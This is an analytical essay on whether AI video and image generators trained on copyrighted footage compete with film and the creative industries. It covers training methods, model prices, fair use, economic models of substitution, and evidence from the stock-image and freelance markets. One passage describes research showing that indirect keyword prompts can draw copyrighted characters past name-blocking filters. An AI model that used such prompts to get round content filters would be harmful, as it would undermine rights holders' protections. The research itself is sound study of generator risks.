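# Do AI Video and Image Generators Trained on Copyrighted Media Compete with Film and the Creative Industries?

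## What are these models, and what would it mean for them to compete with film?

A generative video model is a computer system trained on a very large number of existing clips to produce new video from a text prompt, an image or other video. Image generators do the same for still pictures and share most of the technology. Google, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kuaishou, and many smaller developers sell access to these models. Their customers range from people making jokes for social media to advertising agencies and film-makers.

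Studios, broadcasters, photographers and artists own the copyright in much of the world's well-made footage and pictures. Many of them complain that the models' developers copied their work without paying for it, and that the resulting products now compete with them for sales. They often make these complaints together, but either could be true without the other.

### How a developer builds a video generator

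The companies with the best models publish little about how they make them, but Kandinsky Lab, a Russian group that gives its models away, publishes a good deal. Its current system makes only five-second clips, well short of what the commercial leaders offer, though as far as outsiders can tell, every developer uses the same general method.

Building a video generator starts with collecting video and cutting it into clips. In *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, Kandinsky Lab (2026) reports taking 20 million scenes from a collection it had assembled for an earlier model. Filters had already removed watermarked scenes, text-heavy scenes and near-duplicates, and software then discarded any clip that contained a cut or had an unusual frame rate. Other programs scored the clips for technical quality, looks and movement. The lab also extracted 40 million short soundtracks from the same collection, plus 7 million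 segments in which sound and picture fitted together well. It kept segments showing a person only if the lip movements matched the speech closely enough.

The lab's chapter on data lists all these filters but does not identify the owners of the videos. *MOVA* (2026), which describes another model, reports drawing on "various public datasets". This is slightly more informative, but "public" refers to who can download a dataset, not to whether the owners of the videos agreed to their use.

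Next, the clips need captions. Kandinsky Lab used one AI model to describe each scene in English and Russian, and a second to rewrite each description at four lengths. The video model needs these captions to learn which words go with which images, so that it can follow a text prompt.

Raw video is too bulky to train on directly because the 24 frames in one second of full-HD footage contain about 50 million pixels. Developers therefore run every clip through an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first compresses the clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the second can rebuild a close likeness of the clip from that grid.

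Then comes the main training, in which a large network learns to remove noise. Call the compressed clip *x*, its caption *c*, and a block of pure random noise of the same size *ε*. The developer picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*x_t* = (1 − *t*)·*x* + *t*·*ε*

The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the caption, and has to predict the direction that leads from the clip to the noise, which is *ε* − *x*. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, *θ*, to make the average squared error as small as possible:

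‖*v_θ*(*x_t*, *t*, *c*) − (*ε* − *x*)‖²

This is the usual form of flow matching, the method Kandinsky Lab uses. A network can only get good at this guess by learning regularities such as how cloth folds, how a tracking shot moves, and what tends to be on screen when the caption mentions a courtroom. A final round of training refines the model on far less material. Kandinsky Lab used two sets, of 4,663 and 7,686 scenes, which technical screeners and cinematography experts had judged partly on how well they were shot.

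To generate a clip, the program runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network takes the user's prompt in place of a caption and predicts the direction away from the noise. The program takes a step in that direction and repeats. Kandinsky's fast version runs the network ten times. The autoencoder then turns the result into frames, and another network enlarges them to full HD. A parallel network produces the sound, exchanging information with the video network throughout so that lips and voices match. The program does not look up stored clips at any point in this process.

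Most of the copying happens before any user types a prompt. Developers copy a video when they download it, when they cut and store its scenes, when they compress them, and briefly each time a clip passes through training. Lawyers dispute whether the finished network contains copies. An output can also be a copy if it is close enough to a protected work. In *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, Tushnet (2026) reports that the studios in *Disney v. Midjourney*, a suit over an image and video generator, separately plead that Midjourney copied their characters in training and that it distributed copies of those characters to subscribers.

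Models can produce copyrighted characters even when users don't name them. Training links combinations of words to visual features, so if most pictures captioned with certain words (a video-game plumber in a red cap, say) show one character, that character is the likeliest result for those words. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) tested this by searching LAION, a huge collection of web images with their accompanying text, for the words that most often appeared beside characters' names, then using those words as prompts without the names. A few keywords were often enough, and twenty produced more characters than a detailed paragraph of description. The method also worked on video models. *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Teoh and colleagues, 2023) obtained protected visual features from several image generators with prompts that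 looked unrelated to those features. A filter that blocks famous names will therefore miss some of these outputs, and it cannot determine whether a user wanted Mario or just a plumber.

### What the models of late 2026 can do

Google's newest video model, announced on 5 November, makes clips of up to 15 seconds (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, released in July, makes 30 seconds at a time. Users can extend a clip repeatedly, to several minutes, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 also makes clips of up to 30 seconds, which can be extended to two minutes, with stereo sound, according to 杨's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The same report says that OpenAI has shut down Sora, the best-known American video generator, and that some of its customers went to Chinese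 services.

Video generators used to be noticeably bad at keeping a character's face and clothes the same from shot to shot. Developers have addressed this in two ways. One is to generate several shots and the cuts between them in a single pass. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* explains that Seedance 2.0 already did this in early 2026. The other is to let users supply reference material. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once. *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), from the news portal iFeng (凤凰网), describes a Google demonstration that turns one photograph of a fashion model and product shots of three outfits into a continuous 15-second clip. In the clip, she turns full circle while her face and the cut of the clothes stay the same.

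The best public comparison comes from Arena (2026), a website that ranks models by blind votes between pairs of videos. By 1 December it had collected almost 984,000 votes on 51 text-to-video models.

| Model | Longest single clip | Arena rating | Median cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 15 seconds | 1,541 | $0.70 |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | 30 seconds | 1,505 | $1.54 |
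| Seedance 2.5 at 720p (ByteDance) | 30 seconds | 1,487 | $2.31 |

The gaps between the ratings are smaller than they look. On the usual reading of such ratings, Google's 54-point lead over ByteDance means that voters would prefer Google's clip about 58% of the time. Voters on the site also compare generated clips only with each other, not with footage shot by a film crew, so a high rating is weak evidence about competition with film.

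Price per minute varies far more than quality does. Google charges $0.07 a second at 720p, or $4.20 a minute, which 凤凰网 says is 30% less than the previous version. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking of models that animate a still image, listed prices from $2.55 to $34.12 a minute. The models at those two extremes, FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5, had the same score. Some strong models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* lists those at $2.10 to $10.20 a minute when bought from their makers.

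At $4.20 to $34.12 a minute, ninety minutes of footage costs about $380 to $3,100. If a film-maker discards nineteen clips for every one kept, the cost rises to roughly $7,600 to $61,000, which is still tiny for a professional feature. The price of footage is therefore not what stops people from generating feature films.

A better candidate is the work of getting the footage one wants. In *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) describes using tens of thousands of credits to test Kling 4.0 on the night of its release. The blogger liked the model and wrote that thirty seconds begins to approach a whole scene, but that randomness remains a perennial issue for AI. *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, a test published by the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), found that Seedance 2.5 produced longer and steadier clips than its predecessor but still got details wrong. Another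 TMTPost article, *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*, compared using the model to drawing cards in a game that involves both chance and skill.

ByteDance's own showcase illustrates that skill. The prompt for a Peking opera scene is effectively a shot list that somebody had to write. It refers to four separate images and sets out the camera's path and the performers' movements in timed blocks, from 0 to 5 seconds, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20. People also still have to come up with the story, choose among the takes, edit them into something longer than the models can yet sustain, and take responsibility for the result. Developers are starting to take on some of this work. ByteDance has been testing a product called Seedance Studio that covers the whole process from planning to finished film.

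### What professionals sell

The film industry consists of several kinds of business, and a generator could compete with one while helping another. In development, producers buy a story, pay writers, attach a director and cast, and raise money. Shooting then requires actors, crew, equipment and locations. Afterwards, editors, sound crews and visual effects companies assemble the film. The effects companies typically bid for work by the shot. Finally, distributors sell the finished film to cinemas, broadcasters and streaming services, and market it to the public.

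In the first three of those stages, the studio is the customer. If a generator replaces a concept artist's sketches, a day of filming crowds or an effects shot of a burning city, the artist, the crew or the effects company loses the work and the studio saves money. At the distribution stage, a finished AI-made film or series competes for viewers' time, and the studio itself stands to lose. A claim that AI "competes with Hollywood" can refer to either kind of competition.

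Neighbouring trades seem more exposed than film because they sell shorter work. Stock footage libraries license clips of a few seconds, such as a city at dusk or a handshake in an office, to buyers who often don't care which city or people appear. Many advertisements run for 15 or 30 seconds, which a model can now produce in a single generation, and Google's rotating fashion model is already most of a product advertisement. Illustrators sell single images. Animation falls between these trades and film, since animators make shots of a few seconds each but must keep the same characters consistent across hundreds of them. Length is only a rough guide to exposure, because an advertiser also pays for an idea, for changes made on request and for confidence that nobody will sue.

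### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it, to adapt it (into a sequel, for instance), and to distribute, perform or display it in public. The first two matter most here. Anyone who does any of these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless an exception applies.

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images and sounds, but not ideas or style. Anyone may make a rain-soaked, black-and-white detective film with a saxophone on the soundtrack, but may not copy the shots of an existing one. This distinction matters a great deal for generators because much of what a network learns in training, such as lighting, pacing and the look of a genre, is unprotected, even though the developer had to copy protected films to train it.

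American courts extend copyright to characters who are distinctive and consistent enough to recognise from one work to the next, which plainly includes Spider-Man but not a generic tough cop. Other laws, on likeness and publicity, cover an actor's face. Copyright can also protect a plot if it is specific enough. When the Australian magazine Information Age asked the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall about ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, she thought its clips were perhaps too short to infringe a storyline, but pointed out that characters like Spider-Man and Mario rest on underlying artistic works. Those clips ran to 15 seconds at most. ByteDance now advertises 30-second stories with a setup, a turning point and a resolution, so her point about storylines may not hold for long.

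The main American exception is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new or merely replaces the original.
- The nature of the copied work, with imaginative works such as films getting stronger protection than factual ones.
- How much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was.
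- The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Competition enters mainly through the fourth factor, and trial judges have disagreed about how far it reaches.

### Three questions that people run together

The reactions to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 show how easy it is to confuse different arguments about these models. When a film-maker posted a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt that he had made from a two-line prompt, the screenwriter Rhett Reese responded, "It's likely over for us." The head of the studios' trade association accused ByteDance of "unauthorised use of US copyrighted works on a massive scale". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained that the model "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood". All three, quoted in one Information Age article, were reacting to the same few clips but making different claims.

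Reese was making a forecast about competition. AI output competes if someone uses or watches a generated video in place of something that a professional would otherwise have sold. The fight clip is not evidence either way, because no studio was selling it and the people who shared it may still have gone to the cinema.

Suppose an agency generates an advertisement instead of hiring a film crew. The unlicensed copying caused the crew's loss only if a model trained on licensed, commissioned and public-domain footage would not have replaced the crew. If such a model would have done just as well, the crew would have lost the work anyway, and the copying deprived the footage's owners of a licence fee. If it would have been visibly worse or arrived years later, the copying caused part of the crew's loss. No one can observe this alternative model directly, and developers' secrecy makes its performance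 even harder to estimate. ByteDance, for example, did not answer when Information Age asked whether it had trained Seedance on copyrighted material.

The law may not count this loss as harm, because copyright gives nobody a right to be free of competition. Tushnet reports that the court in the Midjourney case thought evidence of market harm should concern what the studios lost and how the copying might "kill demand for the original". The court also ordered the studios to hand over records of their own approvals of generative AI for consumer images and video featuring the same characters, which it considered relevant to market harm. A union member's lost wages are a real loss, but they fall outside this inquiry and copyright law may have no remedy for them. A fully licensed model could wipe out a stock library's sales without infringing anything. A developer could also be liable for the copies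 it made in training even if nobody uses its model.

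## How could a video generator take work or sales from professional producers?

A video generator can cost professionals money in four ways:

- **Direct substitution:** a buyer uses a generated clip in place of one they would have bought or commissioned.
- **Dilution:** generated videos absorb viewing time that professional work would otherwise have had, although nobody swapped one particular video for another.
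- **Labour replacement:** a studio still makes the film but pays fewer people to do it.
- **Entry:** people who could never afford to make a series now make one, and it competes with those of established producers.

Lost work and lost sales affect different groups. An effects artist who loses her job to a video generator may have worked for a studio whose profits are rising, and she could later use the same software to make her own series.

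### Direct substitution

A generated clip can replace a professional one only if it is good enough for the job and the buyer would have been willing to pay a professional. It also has to be cheaper overall, counting the hours spent writing prompts and rejecting takes.

A generated clip can take work or sales from professional producers even if it doesn't resemble anything they made. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Gans, Greenstein and colleagues, 2025), a report that the US Copyright Office published without endorsing its ideas, gives the example of recording artists who buy songs from songwriters. If a model writes good enough songs for much less, some artists will use those instead, and songwriters will lose income even if no generated song sounds like theirs.

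Competition from generated video ranges from direct substitution to looser kinds. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis, contrasts a user who generates a new episode of the cartoon *BoJack Horseman* with one who asks for an "animated sitcom about depression". The new episode replaces something that only the show's owners could sell or license. The generic sitcom might replace an evening of watching *BoJack*, some other show, or nothing.

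A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

lost revenue = outputs × diversion ratio × price

The diversion ratio is the share of AI outputs that replace something a professional would otherwise have sold. Suppose companies use AI to generate 10,000 clips of a kind that professionals sell for $5,000 each. If the ratio is 2%, professionals lose 200 sales and $1 million. If it is 20%, they lose 2,000 sales and $10 million. The same software and clips could lead to either loss, depending on what the companies would have done without them.

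Much generated video replaces no professional work. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, a book from a British collective that makes creative work with AI, call this the "Christmas card problem", a name they credit to unnamed analysts. Their examples include a teacher's custom illustration and a personalised song for a family party. Their makers would not have hired a professional, so the diversion ratio is zero. Woodbridge and O'Hare say the "vast majority" of AI-assisted creativity is of this kind, but they are arguing a case and give no count. Gans and colleagues accept the principle and add that empirical research is needed to establish how much value AI creates and how much it displaces.

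A low ratio can still mean a large loss, because the low price that attracts casual users also raises the number of outputs. A million clips at a ratio of 0.2% would also cost professionals $10 million. Counting every generation, however, exaggerates the loss. If users keep one take in twenty, 10,000 generations yield only 500 finished clips, and a 20% ratio then costs professionals $500,000. A developer's total of videos generated is therefore nearly useless for estimating the loss.

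Measuring the ratio is hard. Researchers could ask buyers what they would otherwise have done, but people answer such questions badly. It would be better to compare the purchases of advertising agencies that adopted a generator early with those of agencies that adopted it late, and better still to give access to randomly selected customers. Sales records can also help. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) uses product pictures and descriptions to estimate which goods are close substitutes. Its baseline model assumes that customers who give up one product switch to the others in proportion to their sales. For tea, adding images raised the estimated share of these customers who switch to the closest rival by 37 percentage points, but for batteries it made almost no difference. A stock library could similarly check whether sales fell most for the clips that look most like what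 people generate.

Economists had the same problem with online piracy. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, cites studies estimating that piracy reduced sales of music, films and software by between 3.5% and 64%. Other studies found no meaningful loss, or even a gain from word of mouth. These estimates measure changes in sales rather than diversion ratios, so they can't go straight into the formula. They vary widely even though the effect of piracy should be easier to measure, since a pirated film is a perfect copy of a product with a known price.

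### Dilution

Generated videos can also reduce professionals' audiences even when no buyer replaces a particular professional work with an AI one. Suppose 100 professional works share an audience equally. Then 900 AI works arrive, each attracting a twentieth as much viewing as a professional work. Together they attract as much viewing as 45 professional works, so the professionals' share of the audience falls from 100% to 100/145, or 69%.

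This result depends on the weight and on the assumption that total viewing stays the same. The table shows the result for different weights, with the same 100 professional works and 900 AI works.

| Weight of each AI work | Professionals' share of viewing | Growth in total viewing that would cancel their loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 45% |
| 0.20 | 36% | 180% |
| 0.50 | 18% | 450% |

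A weight of 0.05 may be too low. Figures in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imply that self-published novels with substantial AI text sell about half as well per title as those with none. That does not justify using the bottom row for video, because the AI-heavy novels were 20% of the titles rather than 90%, and the weight probably falls as their number grows and they compete more with each other. Book sales also grew over the period. Viewing time has less room to grow because the hours in a day are limited, although people could watch more by spending less time on games or scrolling through photographs.

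Platforms also influence the weight of AI clips. If a video site stops recommending them, their weight may drop close to zero however many clips people upload, and if it promotes them because they are cheap to license, their weight rises. To measure dilution, researchers would need viewing time for each title, reliable labels for the AI titles, and total viewing before and after those titles arrived. Platforms have the viewing figures but often lack the labels.

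How much professionals lose depends on how they are paid. If a service divides a fixed pool of money by minutes watched, a 31% fall in viewing cuts a producer's income from it by 31%. A producer who sold a series to a broadcaster for a flat fee loses nothing until the next negotiation, when the broadcaster may offer less because ratings have fallen.

The Christmas card problem, that people generate things they would never have paid a professional to make, is a weaker objection when the competition is for viewing time. A clip sent only to someone's grandmother doesn't affect anyone's ratings, but if its maker posts it publicly and a million people watch it, it takes up a good deal of viewing time.

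### Labour replacement

The number of jobs in visual effects is the number of films made each year multiplied by the effects work in each. Suppose studios make 100 films a year and each takes 50 person-years of effects work, for a total of 5,000 person-years. If generators halve the work per film, the total drops to 2,500, and studios would have to make 200 films a year to keep the same number of jobs.

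Halving the cost of effects seems a weak reason to make twice as many films, because effects are only part of a film's budget. If they account for 20% of the cost (another hypothetical figure), the film becomes only 10% cheaper. Savings elsewhere would lower the cost further. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite industry estimates that AI could cut 15% to 20% from the budget of a $200 million film across pre-production and post-production. Even with a 20% cut, a studio that kept its total spending constant could make only 25% more films. In the example, that would mean 125 films and 3,125 person-years of effects work, over a third less work than before.

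Directors could also put more effects into each film. This is a more promising way to save the jobs because the price of each shot has fallen by about half. If directors respond by ordering twice as many shots, employment recovers even if no more films are made. The result therefore depends on how strongly demand for effects shots responds to their price, which can't be measured by counting film releases.

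Gans and colleagues reach the same ambiguous conclusion about creative work in general. Higher productivity lets fewer people make the same number of works, but cheaper works sell in larger numbers. Demand for creators rises if producers pass the savings on through lower prices and buyers respond strongly. It falls if prices drop only a little or buyers respond weakly. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) provides some early evidence that buyers can respond strongly. After an anime image generator leaked, prices fell in the affected part of a Chinese art-commissioning platform, but orders and revenue rose. In film, savings seem unlikely to lower prices much, since a cinema ticket costs about the same whether the film cost $5 million or $200 million. Most of any extra demand for creators would have to come from producers who decide to make more films.

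The best data would be hours of paid work per finished minute, by type of job, along with the number of productions and shots. From employment totals alone, researchers cannot tell a studio that needs fewer artists per film from one that has cancelled half its films or moved them abroad.

### Entry

Cheaper production also lets in newcomers, who do more harm to established producers when hits are hard to predict. Gans and colleagues argue that this is the case in entertainment, and quote the screenwriter William Goldman's line about the film business, "nobody knows anything". If studios could reliably tell which projects would succeed, they would already be making all the good ones, and lower costs would add only films that were slightly too weak to fund before. When success is mostly luck, the additional projects include some big hits. A newcomer can therefore take a large audience with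 one series, whereas in dilution many new works together take a little from every producer.

Peukert describes an earlier, massive increase in new books, songs and films as digital technology lowered the costs of making, promoting and distributing them. Gans and colleagues point out that recorded music lost half its revenue during the piracy years, yet the production of new music did not decline. So established companies can lose income even while more new work is produced than ever, which is good for audiences but does little to help those companies.

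Woodbridge and O'Hare predict that "micro-studios" of two to five people will make feature-length films without a studio's money. These newcomers would also have to find an audience, and a video generator does little to reduce the cost of marketing or help sell the film to a streaming service. They could enter the market most easily on platforms where anyone can upload and an algorithm recommends videos to viewers.

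New producers who use video generators also hire people. A director who generates the battle scenes may still pay actors, an editor and a composer for a film that would not otherwise exist. To tell whether these jobs make up for those lost elsewhere, researchers would need to know how many first-time producers released work, how much they paid the people they hired, and whether they drew viewers away from established producers.

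### A model in which the middle of the market disappears

The most detailed theory of how these forces combine comes from Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, who model a market in which all works lie on a single scale of quality. A consumer whose taste for quality is *θ* gets this much benefit from a work of quality *q* at price *p*:

*U* = *θq* − *p* − *β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

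*D* is the volume of AI content. The last term represents the nuisance of searching through it, and *β* and *η* determine how severe that is. Human creators' costs rise with the square of quality, and only skilled people can reach the highest quality. AI production is far cheaper, but its quality has a fixed cap.

A hypothetical example shows why this splits the market. Suppose the best human work has a quality of 100 and costs $5,000. By the square rule, human work of quality 70 costs $2,450. AI offers quality 65 for $250. A buyer who chooses quality 70 over the AI version pays $2,200 more for five extra points, or $440 a point. Choosing quality 100 instead costs $4,750 more than the AI version for 35 extra points, or about $136 a point. Anyone who cares enough about quality to reject the AI version will want something much better than 70, so nobody makes work of quality 70. Zhang and Zhang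 call this gap the "middle-class hollow". Creators below it leave the market or use AI themselves, and only the most skilled continue as before.

In the paper's main numerical example, AI work costs 5% as much as human work and reaches 65% of its quality. The share of consumers who buy human work falls from 14.4% to 12.8%, while 35.4% buy AI work. Even if every customer lost by human creators switched to AI, only about 4.5% of AI purchases would have replaced a human sale. Most AI buyers had previously bought nothing, which is consistent with the Christmas card problem.

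The human creators still do badly. To keep their customers they cut their price from 2.32 to 2.00, and their revenue falls by 23%. Lost sales account for slightly less than half of that, and lower prices on the remaining sales for the rest. The diversion formula leaves out the price cuts entirely, so a researcher who measured the ratio perfectly could still miss most of the damage. (Zhang and Zhang also report a 72.3% fall in the average price, but their own prices and market shares give about 42%.)

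Zhang and Zhang then simulate 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. The human creators almost vanish between periods 40 and 60, and about 18% of them survive by moving from technical to creative skill. These results deserve little weight as predictions, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some but not all of the humans survive. They also assumed that AI improves about five times faster at technical work than at creative work, so it is unsurprising that the creative people lasted longer.

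The split itself rests on several assumptions that look doubtful for video:

- **A fixed cap on AI quality.** Video generators have improved quickly. If the cap rises, the gap moves up the scale, and producers who escaped to better work find themselves in it again. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a model of creators on a platform, allows AI content to be better than human content, in which case the top may not be safe either.
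- **No mixing.** Creators in the model must choose between human and AI production. A real producer can film the actors and generate the street behind them, at a cost somewhere between the two. Such hybrids could fill the gap.
- **One scale of quality.** Viewers also choose by language, genre, cast and whether they liked the previous season. A mediocre detective series set in someone's home town may have no close substitute at any price.
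- **No dependence on human work.** In *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024), AI output is more useful to consumers when people create more, because developers have more and fresher material to train on. Driving out human creators would then weaken the product that replaced them.

Early data fit parts of the missing-middle theory. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that on the Japanese art site Pixiv, AI pictures got more views than human ones in the middle of the popularity range, but human pictures had three times as many views at the 99th percentile. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the artists who left a stock-image site after AI sellers arrived were probably the weaker ones. That looks more like ordinary competition at the bottom than a missing middle. A proper test for video would track the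 number and income of producers at every budget level, including those who adopt AI.

The model's result does not depend on copyright, so a fully licensed generator of the same quality and price would split the market in the same way.

### Why generic work is more exposed than feature films

Video generators should directly replace cheap, generic work well before they replace feature films. Someone buying a stock clip can usually describe it in a sentence and loses almost nothing by discarding a bad version. Woodbridge and O'Hare, who are otherwise optimistic about creative jobs, concede that AI displaces standard stock images, basic templates and generic background music.

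Generating video gets harder as buyers become more particular. Each extra requirement, such as a certain actor's expression or continuity with the previous scene, means more prompts and more rejected takes. A small business with $300 to spend may accept a wrong detail that a car company would pay thousands to avoid. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) mainly models licence payments, but in one version of its model, demand for human creators returns when prompting takes enough effort.

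The buyer of a stock clip who switches to a generator also saves nearly the whole price, but a cinemagoer who switches to an AI-made feature saves nothing if the ticket costs the same. The AI-made feature therefore has to compete on its merits with films that have famous actors, known characters and large marketing budgets. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) recounts a similar view about books from Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled on a suit by thirteen authors against Meta. He speculated that well-known authors with a distinctive style would be harder to replace.

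How easily a video generator could replace a production depends more on how generic the content is than on how low the budget is. An expensive commercial showing a car on a mountain road might not be very difficult to generate, but a cheap documentary built on two years of access to one family would be.

Video generators could replace labour even on the most distinctive feature films, which contain hundreds of short, closely specified pieces of work, such as extending a set, filling a stadium or removing a wire. A studio can generate these without changing what draws an audience, so people who work on big films could lose jobs long before the films lose viewers.

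## What happened in markets where AI images and books already sell?

Image generators good enough for commercial use reached the public in 2022, and AI-written novels soon followed, so economists have several years of records on how human work sold alongside AI work. They have much less data on film because useful video generators came later. The image and book markets can still show whether direct substitution, dilution and entry happen in practice, and roughly how strong each effect is.

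### How to separate the effect of AI from everything else

Most researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in sales in a group exposed to AI with the change in an unexposed group. Simply comparing sales before and after the generators arrived would reveal little about their effect, because sales also rise and fall for other reasons.

Suppose clients on a freelance site post 1,000 illustration jobs a week before image generators arrive and 720 afterwards. Over the same period, bookkeeping jobs, which image generators can't do, fall from 500 to 450. Since bookkeeping fell by 10%, illustration would presumably have fallen to 900 anyway. The actual figure of 720 is 20% below that, so the estimated effect is a 20% loss rather than 28%:

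(720 / 1,000) ÷ (450 / 500) − 1 = −20%

This comparison works only if the two kinds of job would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers can check whether their trends matched in earlier months, but not whether they would have kept matching. AI must also not have affected the comparison group. If chatbots caused half of the fall in bookkeeping, illustration would have dropped only to 950 without AI, and the true loss is 24%.

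### Did clients hire fewer artists?

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed 1.2 million jobs posted on a large freelance site between July 2021 and July 2023. In the year after the first major image generator opened to the public in July 2022, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to postings for data entry, video services and audio services. Up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the relative fall was 13%. The version published in *Management Science* in 2025 kept the 17% estimate.

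That estimate is less reliable than it looks because it is based on only five types of job. Readers can use the averages in the 2024 draft to work out roughly what the estimate would have been with each comparison job alone.

| Type of job | Change in average postings | Estimated loss of image work with this comparison alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | −30% | |
| 3D modelling | −27% | |
| Data entry | −22% | 9% |
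| Video services | −13% | 18% |
| Audio services | −7% | 24% |

Image work did worse than all three, so the evidence for a loss is fairly convincing, but any estimate of its size from 9% to 24% is defensible. Demirci and colleagues also tried other statistical methods. With one of them, they estimated a loss of about 10% and found almost no effect on 3D modelling.

The table also shows video work in the comparison group. Demirci and colleagues put it there because they counted it among "fields where human labor provides unique value". That was reasonable in 2022, but it means the most-quoted study of AI and freelance artists can't show any effect on video. Anyone repeating the study with 2026 data would have to treat video as exposed to AI.

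A lost posting also doesn't always mean a lost job, since clients on the site awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) instead measured freelancers' work and income. They used records from the freelance site Upwork, as they explain on VoxEU, and dated the arrival of image generators to April 2022, when DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. Freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both work and income compared with others. In an earlier version of the paper, Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good track record protected freelancers, and some evidence that the top freelancers fared worse. This doesn't fit well with the theory that AI takes work from mid-level creators but not from the best ones.

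Both studies are early evidence, limited to short online jobs and the image generators of 2022, and later research is more mixed. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a review of work on the wider labour market, concludes that AI changes demand unevenly by age, skill and exposure rather than cutting jobs across the board. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) describes research by Makridis on American artists' jobs and wages from 2017 to 2024, using national data that include the self-employed. The main finding was that the jobs remained but the tasks changed. However, Makridis ranked artistic occupations by their exposure to language models, which is a poor guide to who competes with an image generator. Adobe (2026) reports that demand for dedicated creative roles rose in two waves of US job postings, but it sells AI tools to people in those roles.

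In a spring 2026 survey of about 300 visual creators in Japan, 22% said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, most often because companies ordered less from them, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes a Freelance League of Japan survey that put the share at about 12%, including 2.7% who had lost more than half their income. Neither survey compared respondents with workers unexposed to AI, and artists who blame AI for a bad year may be wrong about the cause.

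These findings are compatible. Freelance sites handle small jobs that a client can describe in a paragraph, which are the easiest to do with AI. An employed designer can spend the time AI saves on something else, without any change appearing in national statistics.

### Did customers buy AI images instead of human ones?

The best evidence comes from a large stock image site. In December 2022 the site announced that artists would be able to sell AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label the images and could not use AI for pictures featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the brand ban to form a comparison group. They collected almost 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms and compared ordinary terms such as "tennis ball" with brand names such as Starbucks. The site sets uniform prices, so AI sellers could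 not undercut other sellers.

Goldberg (2026) gave updated estimates in a May 2026 talk, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. The estimates have the same direction in both versions, but some changed a lot in size.

| Change relative to brand-name searches | 2025 draft | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images per month | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
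| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

(The draft and the article by Stanford Graduate School of Business give the rise in total sales as 39%. That is the raw coefficient from an equation in logarithms, which works out at 48%.)

On the 2026 estimates, a search term that once produced 100 sales now produces 182, made up of 72 human-made images and 110 AI images. Human-made images lost 28 sales, which implies that about a quarter of the AI sales replaced a human-made one and the rest were new business. This rough diversion ratio is far higher than the 4.5% implied by Zhang and Zhang's model.

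The true ratio could be higher still because Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how many times. Their main 2025 estimates assumed that every sale happened in the month the image appeared, which implies a diversion ratio of about 40%. When they instead spread the sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the fall in human sales stayed at about a third. This implies that roughly 70% of AI sales replaced human ones. The loss of sales for human-made images therefore looks well established, but the growth of the total market looks uncertain.

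The comparison group also has problems. Before the change, 82% of new pictures in the brand-name searches sold, against 24% in the ordinary ones, so the two markets were already very different. Artists could also have moved into brand pictures to avoid competing with AI, which would make the fall in the ordinary searches look too large. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with brand searches chosen partly to limit this problem and got similar results. Some customers may also have stopped buying pictures of tennis balls because they could generate their own. AI would have caused that loss, but the site's decision to sell AI images would not.

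The quality of the remaining human work on the site rose slightly, which is evidence that mostly weaker artists left. Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a program trained to predict which pictures would sell. But sales of human-made images also became much more concentrated among a few artists, which suggests that some of those who left had been selling a meaningful amount.

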